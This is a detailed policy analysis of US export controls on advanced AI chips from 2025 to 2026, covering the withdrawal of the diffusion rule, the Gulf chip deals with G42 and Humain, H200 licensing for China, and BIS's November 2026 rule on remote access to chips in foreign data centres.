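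Anthropic and the Carnegie researchers both wanted to tighten the exception for small orders, which let each buyer get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The Carnegie researchers suggested a limit of about 300, doubling annually for three years as chips improved. The Carnegie researchers also wanted to raise India's ceiling and drop the 7% limit, while still requiring large US cloud companies to keep most of their computing power in the United States.

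### The announcement

BIS withdrew the rule instead of amending it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It gave no figures and did not respond to the argument about where the largest clusters should be. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement later.

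The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that several news outlets connected the announcement to plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the campus could hold about 3.6 million H100s. The diffusion rule would have allowed an approved national operator 320,000 in 2027, so filling the campus would have required at least a dozen such operators or a change to the rule. The timing does not prove that the campus caused the withdrawal, but the administration would have had difficulty keeping both the rule and the plans for the campus.

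### Eighteen months as an unenforced regulation

A press release cannot amend a regulation, so the diffusion rule remained in the EAR. Companies knew that BIS did not intend to punish them for ignoring it, but they had no formal change in the law to rely on. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they had to decide how much risk to accept. BIS had not specifically addressed the new controls on model weights, and it did not explain in its announcement whether a Saudi buyer could still use the exception for small orders, which was more generous than the rules it had replaced.

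The most serious doubt was about the headquarters test, which the diffusion rule had moved to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS took until May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, to confirm that the test still applied.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. If the press release counted as a rule, Congress might have had a way to challenge BIS's decision even though BIS hadn't changed any regulation.

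The replacement was slow to appear. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), BIS said in its published regulatory plans that it intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and create a more streamlined framework. In July 2025, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked for the new rule to encourage companies to keep most of their frontier training infrastructure in the United States. They agreed that the old rule had been too complicated. The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule* reported that the administration was considering that week whether to issue any replacement. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026, but it did not formally repeal most of the diffusion rule until November.

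### A duty attached to training

On the day it announced the withdrawal, BIS (2025) also published a policy statement on the use of chips to train AI models. It identified three activities that could require a licence:

- A company supplies advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the recipient will use them to train models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.
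- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for such training, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer.
- A US person, which includes American companies and citizens, provides a service or other support for such training.

In each case, the company needed a licence only if it also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster read this as a two-step test. Training for a Chinese customer was a warning sign, which the supplier had to investigate before deciding whether it knew of a prohibited use. A supplier could not protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

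BIS was applying existing restrictions. Its 2009 opinion on cloud computing had already required US providers to get a licence before knowingly assisting certain weapons programmes. BIS now added a formal warning to companies that training could lead to uses in such programmes. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* explains that the guidance was not a regulation but could give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. After the warning, a provider would have found it harder to argue that it had never considered the possibility.

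The third activity mattered for rented chips. An American company that rents a cluster in Virginia to a Chinese developer provides a service without exporting any hardware. A Malaysian provider with no American owners or staff would not be a US person, though its chips could still be subject to the EAR and the rules on transfers. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

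The duty had no minimum size, so in principle it covered a Chinese military-intelligence contractor training a small model on 500 rented chips. But an Indian developer could train a model in Malaysia using 10²⁷ operations without triggering it, as long as the work was not for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The diffusion rule would have restricted many providers from hosting that run because of its size and the location of the developer's headquarters. Without the rule, Malaysia had no ceiling on its total computing power, and most buyers there could continue to import chips without a licence.

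Suppliers would often have struggled to apply the new test. A general-purpose model can be used to write advertisements or analyse intercepted messages, and its developer may not decide on every use before training it. A supplier can check who owns the customer and whether it has military contracts, but neither check establishes how the finished model will be used. BIS also said in its press release that the guidance covered inference (running finished models), but the policy statement dealt only with training.

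BIS published two other guidance documents that day. One warned that companies risked breaking US law by using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because the manufacturers had probably made them in violation of export controls. According to Steptoe, the warning applied to companies anywhere in the world. BIS made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test its capabilities. The warning gave Tier 2 buyers a legal reason to avoid the Chinese suppliers that critics of the diffusion rule had feared they would choose.

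The other document listed 11 warning signs of diversion, such as a buyer that had never ordered advanced chips before October 2022. BIS also told sellers to look more closely at data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for such chips, according to Reed Smith. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,000 H100s. Data centres above that size could expect more questions from their suppliers, but the guidance did not limit how many chips they could buy.

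## Government deals and case-by-case licences, May 2025 to autumn 2026

After BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies in India, Poland and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence or a deal. Companies in the Gulf still needed a licence under the 2023 requirement. Because there was no longer a published limit on how many chips each country could have, the Trump administration settled the quantities in talks with each government, a state-backed local company and several American companies. For China, BIS wrote a separate policy that covered the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

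### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build it on ten square miles and operate it with several American companies, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The two governments reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). They also promised to cooperate on checking customers' identities. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

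The announcement did not specify how many chips the Emirates could import. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) gives the same yearly number but describes the chips as H100s, all for G42. The type of chip matters because a GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100.

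The administration presented the deal as good for American industry. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Sacks also said the Emirates would finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as those in the Emirates. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that the Emirates agreed to align their security regulations with American ones.

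It is hard to tell how much American construction resulted from the matching clause. The Emirates had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States in March 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had joined OpenAI's American data-centre project in January. In November, the Emirati ambassador described investments in US data centres, energy and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Some of this money would probably have gone to the United States without the chip deal, although Emirati officials may have hoped for chips in return from the beginning.

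### From licences to a list of approved buyers

The first licences came slowly and went to American companies. Microsoft disclosed that it had received one in September 2025 for GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s. That is between 5,000 and 7,500 chips, depending on whether Microsoft compared the two models by TPP or by their speed on 16-bit numbers. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, notes reports of further licences in early October for Nvidia to supply American customers in the Emirates.

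G42 had to wait until November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department attached security and reporting conditions but did not publish them in detail. An analyst told Broadband Breakfast that progress was slow and that officials had approved only a fraction of the promised chips.

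In July 2026, BIS replaced this process for the largest buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which moved the country into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. The move would normally have ended the chip licence requirement as BIS was then enforcing it. BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates but exempted three groups of buyers:

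- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until April 6, 2027.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped review data-centre companies under the 2024 programme, have no stated role.

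The rule does not limit how many chips an approved buyer can import, set a security standard for data centres, or restrict the size of the models that companies train in them. The EAR's restrictions on military and weapons-related uses still apply. BIS justified the change by citing Emirati military cooperation, investment and export controls. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy wrote that it was unclear what the United States had received in return.

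The expiry date gives the US government some leverage over G42. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again if they had not "become U.S. companies" by April 2027, but it did not define the phrase. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that G42's executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already owned shares, as The Next Web points out, so the talks concerned control of the company as well as American investment.

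### What stood in Abu Dhabi by December 2026

In December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished two buildings that would provide the campus's first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna was starting to test the buildings' equipment before regular use. The company was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

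Two hundred megawatts is a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the planned campus. Newer chips need more power than H100s, and in a Saudi project that uses Nvidia's two latest generations, each chip accounts for about 3.1 kilowatts. At that rate, the two buildings could hold about 64,000 chips. If these were all GB300s in one cluster, they could perform roughly 5 × 10²⁶ training operations in 90 days. This estimate counts each GB300 as 2.5 H100s, roughly its speed advantage in 16-bit arithmetic. The buildings are large enough for a run well above the diffusion rule's 10²⁶ threshold, once they have the chips.

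The rest of the campus may differ from the plan that the two presidents unveiled. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A month later, its armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters then reported, citing six unnamed people, that the Emirates were redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

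Spreading chips across several sites would matter more for training than for serving users, because chatbot requests can go to any site with available chips. For training, operators would have to connect the sites with very fast links, at extra cost, or keep each run within one smaller site.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia set up Humain in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Nvidia planned to supply 18,000 GB300s in a first phase, and the November licence covered nearly twice that number. Saudi leaders also promised to invest in the United States, and Phenomenal World puts the total at up to $1 trillion.

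American companies were supposed to run most of the computing power in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia's Humain owns and operates more of its own, but it also wants American customers. In October 2026, it announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, about 27,000 chips, with deliveries from that quarter into 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). By the end of August, Humain was also serving customers with AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

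Humain's targets are far larger, at 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Hancock cites official figures showing that all Saudi data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. The AI share was presumably much smaller.

Saudi Arabia did not get the Emirates' new status, and Humain still needs licences. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors would help pay for construction and prepare Humain for an arrangement like G42's.

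### The deals beside the diffusion rule

The Emirati numbers look very large next to the ceiling the diffusion rule would have set for the country. The figures in the table are H100 equivalents, converted by TPP as they would have been under the rule, on the assumption that all the chips are GB300s.

| Amount | GB300s | H100 equivalents | Multiple of basic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 13,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
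| Allocation with government assurances | 26,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| G42's licence of November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 | 2.7 |
| G42's reported share for one year | 100,000 | 380,000 | 7.6 |
| Reported Emirati total for one year | 500,000 | 1.9 million | 38 |

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because chips for approved companies would not have counted toward the ceiling. As an approved national operator, G42 could have held 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027. Its November licence would have fitted within that quota from the second quarter of 2026. Its reported share of the full deal would have exceeded the quota, since one year's supply of 100,000 GB300s is more than even the 2027 limit. If the chips were H100s, as Phenomenal World says, G42 could have taken 100,000 every year without exceeding its quota.

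The American companies' share would have been harder to fit within the diffusion rule. Over three years they would have received 1.2 million GB300s, or about 4.6 million H100 equivalents. National approvals would have covered that many only if about 15 companies had each used a full 2027 quota. Universal approval would have let each company place at most 7% of its computing power in any one such country, so together the companies would have needed about 65 million H100 equivalents worldwide. The rule would have allowed the chips that the US government had licensed to G42 by the end of 2025, but not the full deal that the two countries announced.

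The deals also dropped the diffusion rule's restrictions on training. Under the July 2026 rule, OpenAI can import any number of chips and train a closed model in the Emirates with more than 10²⁶ operations without asking BIS. An unnamed official quoted in Just Security, a law and policy journal, indicated in 2025 that "the most powerful A.I. training facility" might be in the Emirates by 2029. The Biden administration had written the diffusion rule largely to prevent that.

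Negotiation gave the US government things it could not easily have obtained through a general rule, such as American operators, promises of investment and pressure on G42 to change its ownership. But other governments could not read the terms to work out what they would have to offer. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that the United States needs formal oversight and a consistent international framework for the Gulf deals to produce a lasting advantage.

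### The exports programme and a draft general rule

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the programme, groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, with chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a selected consortium selling to Riyadh would still need a BIS licence for the chips.

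Officials also considered turning the Gulf approach into a general rule. Reuters reported in March 2026 on a draft whose requirements grew with the size of the order. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have qualified for easier treatment. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring the buyer's government to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. An order of 200,000 GB300s would equal about 760,000 H100s, or 15 times the old country allocation.

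The department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Middle East and would not return to the diffusion rule. It withdrew the planned rule from White House review later that month. By autumn 2026, the US government had still not published a formula for how many chips a country could receive or what it had to give in exchange.

### H200s for China

In January 2026, BIS adopted a narrower policy for China, agreeing to review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

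The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity that American customers need. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half its total shipments of that product for use in the United States. The buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application has to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS did not limit the size of the models that an approved buyer could train.

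An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia cannot use it to send H200s straight from the factory in Taiwan to Shanghai. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff when they arrive there.

Chinese companies could get H200s more easily at home than in Malaysia, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for their data centres outside China. The distinction is odd if the aim was to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, because a developer in Hangzhou can use a cluster in either country. It makes more sense as part of a bargain over sales to China, and it encouraged Chinese companies to build data centres at home.

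Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If they all matched the H200, that would be nearly 18 times the diffusion rule's allocation for India. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

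The committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation in the quarter that ended on October 25 (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

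Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. They would be worth around $15 billion, six times Nvidia's sales for the quarter, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate was too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. A cluster of that size could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ training operations in 90 days, about a third of 10²⁶.

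### Which countries have the computing power

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. Their data, collected with Epoch AI, covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, and companies may be more secretive about clusters in some countries than in others. The SemiAnalysis figures that Harithas used put the American share lower, at more than half, but they measured the capacity of AI data centres, not the speed of the chips.

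Both estimates date from around the start of 2025, before the Gulf agreements. Two buildings in Abu Dhabi could not have changed the order much by late 2026, when American companies were working on single sites of a gigawatt or more.

### How much of this do export rules explain?

The American lead over its allies has little to do with export controls. Companies from Germany, Japan and France could buy as many chips as they liked throughout this period, yet their countries had only small shares of the world's AI computing power. The biggest cloud companies and most of the leading developers are American, and they had the money to build large clusters near home and the customers to fill them. Electricity is expensive in Germany and Japan, and new sites everywhere need permits and a grid connection.

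The rules explain more in China's case, because Chinese companies had the money and the demand for far more advanced chips than they could legally buy. But in the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government stopped most H200 sales, even though the chips had US licences and willing buyers.

The effect of export controls is hardest to judge in the Gulf, because G42 needed both chip licences and a new power supply. Licensing clearly delayed its chips, since G42 waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for its first approval under it. But at full capacity the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Even with unlimited chips from the day of the announcement, G42 would have needed years to build the power supply.

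Saudi financing also suggests that electricity is a serious constraint. In November 2026, a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, and up to $293 million for chips that would use only 25 megawatts. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) takes this as a sign that Saudi Arabia is shorter of power connections than of chips. That is plausible, but a sensible developer would build the grid connections first in any case, because substations take longer to build than chips do to deliver, and they become outdated more slowly.

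Humain also needs capital and customers. Hancock reports that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state money, and that Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public. Humain's planned venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use data centres or hire staff in Saudi Arabia, which suggests that Humain does not expect customers to come on their own. These causes are hard to separate from the controls, since an American investor in G42 would bring both money and a better claim to chips.

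The most useful evidence would be the dates when each large site's power was connected, its building was ready, BIS granted the licence, the chips arrived and a customer began using them. A finished building with power but no licence would show that export rules were the constraint. Licensed chips in a warehouse would point to a different constraint, as they did in Hong Kong. BIS holds the licensing dates but rarely publishes them for individual projects.

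Rental prices would also help show whether export rules are keeping chips scarce in Riyadh. If they are, an hour on a GB300 should cost more there than in a country with similar power costs and no licence requirement.

The July 2026 rule also allows a rough test of how much licences mattered, because the largest buyers in the Emirates no longer needed them and those in Saudi Arabia still did. If licences were the main obstacle, construction and chip deliveries should speed up in Abu Dhabi relative to Riyadh during 2027. The comparison is imperfect because Iran named the Emirati campus as a target and G42's approval may lapse in April. BIS's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries will allow a test of whether adding licences slows construction and deliveries. To measure the effect on frontier training, researchers would need to compare the largest single cluster in each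 country, because a country's total capacity can grow quickly through small data centres that only run finished models.

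## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips abroad

While US officials negotiated how many chips G42 and Humain could buy, Chinese developers were renting other companies' chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan. US export rules generally allowed this, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for supplying advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also added a licence requirement for five countries and repealed most of the diffusion rule.

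### Chinese customers in other companies' data centres

Newspapers identified several of the largest rentals, all involving Blackwell chips, the generation that followed the H100. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of them for a data centre in Jakarta, and that its customer would be INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. In December, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had contracted, through an intermediary, for most of an Osaka site with about 15,000 chips, owned by the Japanese company Datasection. In March 2026, the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The buyers of the chips were not Chinese, so the headquarters test did not apply.

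These reports describe individual contracts, and ByteDance's was still a plan. Nobody has published a reliable total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a later Journal investigation that found giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Stanciuc connects the review to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that had drawn attention to the gap in the controls.

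Congress had meanwhile been working on a bill to give BIS direct power over rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed a new version on January 12, 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected cloud companies to need better customer checks and records of individual transactions.

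The Senate had its own version, S. 3519, but the bill was not yet law in December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among legislation "on the way". If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS acted first, during a political scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Huang returned later in November. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

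BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule's authorship does not affect what companies have to do, but BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that other officials wrote.

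### When a supplier needs a licence

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports advanced chips from the United States, reexports them between foreign countries or transfers them within one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The control also covers computers that contain such chips, and related software and technology.

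Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 5,000 H100s to an Indian-owned data centre in Mumbai, knowing that the operator will rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the threshold. But the test concerns chips used in the data centre, whoever uses them, so the server maker would seem to need a licence for all 5,000, including the 4,000 meant for Indian customers.

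This gives the operator a strong reason to turn away large Chinese customers, or at least to serve them from a separate site. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving them separately. The firm also warns that BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that an operator has networked to work as one, so an operator could not stay under the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of two such buildings.

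The words "to or for" suggest that the computing power counts if a Chinese company is the real user, even when a Japanese intermediary signs the contract, as reportedly happened when Tencent rented computing power in Osaka. The rule still applies only if the supplier knows about the arrangement, but a server maker that deliberately avoided asking about an operator's customers would be taking a risk.

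BIS also closed a possible loophole. A company might have built controlled American chips into a large foreign-made system and argued that the system contained too little US content for the EAR to apply. Under section 744.24, the chips remain controlled inside the system, however small their share of its value.

### A threshold of about 760 H100s

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in cabinets of 72, so three full cabinets are enough to exceed the threshold. For a 90-day run on H100s at 40% utilisation:

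**Training operations = 12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = about 2.3 × 10²⁴**

At that speed, a developer would need about two years to match outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence.

The reported rentals were all far larger. The table treats every Blackwell chip as a B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, and assumes the customer uses all the chips in one cluster.

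| Customer | Location | Reported chips | Multiple of threshold | Training operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,300 | 7 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | Osaka | 15,000 | 45 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

A Chinese developer could not rent a cluster useful for frontier training at one site without exceeding the threshold. Many customers with no interest in frontier training would exceed it too, such as a Chinese bank that ran a customer-service model on 800 H100s.

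Law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer at a site or to all of them combined. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by Wiley, refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". An operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies if the limit applied to each separately, but the second rental would exceed the limit if BIS adds them together. Adding them together seems the more natural reading of "aggregate", but that word could refer only to the chips. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

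The threshold also does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A customer could rent 750 H100s for three years without reaching it, but renting 1,000 for a week apparently would. Suppliers will find such short rentals especially hard to predict, since cloud companies often add and remove capacity as customers' needs change.

### New customers, existing contracts and recommendation systems

If an operator first finds Chinese customers after its chips arrive, Section 744.24 treats the new use as an in-country transfer. If the Mumbai operator bought its chips for Indian customers and decided in 2028 to rent 1,000 to the Shanghai developer, it would need a licence, even though no chip had moved. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. A company that bought the data centre from its first owner would face the same restriction.

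The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centres that already provided computing power above the threshold to companies covered by the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue the service. Without one, they may "face future export restrictions" under the rule. Operators that first exceed the threshold after November 19 do not get the 90 days. BIS separately allowed certain shipments already on their way to finish their journeys by December 21.

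The warning about future restrictions is weaker than an ordinary prohibition. BIS may have chosen it because an unchanged rental contract involves no new export, reexport or transfer for which it could require a licence. BIS can still refuse the operator more chips, which is a serious threat to most large operators because they depend on regular deliveries. A data centre that already had all the chips it wanted could more easily keep serving its Chinese customer until the hardware became outdated.

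BIS exempted the commercial recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance and Alibaba run large services of this kind outside China, so the exemption could protect a considerable part of their business. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because a customer could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and later begin training a language model on some of them. The rental would then fall under the rule again, but to detect this the operator would have to know what its customer was computing.

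### Licences for Malaysia and four other countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS justified this requirement by the risk of diversion, which a rule about rentals would not address. A smuggler can claim to be equipping a local data centre and then send the chips to China, but a licence application lets officials examine the buyer before delivery.

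The rule excludes companies headquartered in the United States and the subsidiaries of American parents. According to Stan, the exclusion depends on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster says the chip supplier must make. Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, can therefore keep importing chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. A German or Japanese cloud company building in Johor also has to apply, although the diffusion rule would have treated its home country as a close partner.

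BIS probably trusts American companies more because it can investigate and punish them more easily. But the exclusion gives Malaysian owners a reason to lease their buildings to American cloud companies, which was also a likely effect of the diffusion rule.

The exclusion covers only the country requirement. If an American company in Johor wanted to rent 5,000 H100s to ByteDance, its supplier would apparently still need a licence under section 744.24. The country requirement would not have covered Tencent's rental in Osaka, since Japan is not on the list. A locally owned data centre in Malaysia with large Chinese customers would need to satisfy both parts of the rule.

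The rule also tightened the January 2025 checks on companies that make or package advanced chips. An advanced logic chip is presumed to be a controlled data-centre chip, and these companies now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. Stan reports that the stricter checks cover designers in the countries now facing a licence requirement. A Chinese designer would therefore find it harder to order processors through a new company in Singapore.

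### What BIS repealed and kept

The November rule removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, including the country allocations and the exceptions for Tier 1 companies and small orders. It also removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, along with its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A company in Malaysia can now train a closed model of any size and send the weights to a customer in Brazil without the permission the diffusion rule would have required.

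The repeal also ended some of the uncertainty that BIS had created in May 2025. A Saudi buyer, for example, now knows whether it can use the exception for small orders. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for Saudi Arabia and the other countries it had added in 2023, although it had continued to enforce them.

Two parts of the diffusion rule survived. One is a licence exception for manufacturing, which helps companies move advanced chips between countries during development and production. The other, which is much more important for controlling clusters abroad, is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Section 744.24 depends on that scope. Without it, BIS would have had much less power over a shipment from Taiwan to an Indian-owned data centre in Mumbai, even if half the site's customers were Chinese.

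### A control on customers, enforced through supply

Under the rule, BIS requires a licence for supplying the chips, or for changing how the owner uses them, and a customer's remote access determines when that requirement applies. A Malaysian company still does not export anything when it lets a Chinese customer log in. Wiley accordingly concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely abandon it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's analysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is fair to the rule's purpose but misleading about its legal form.

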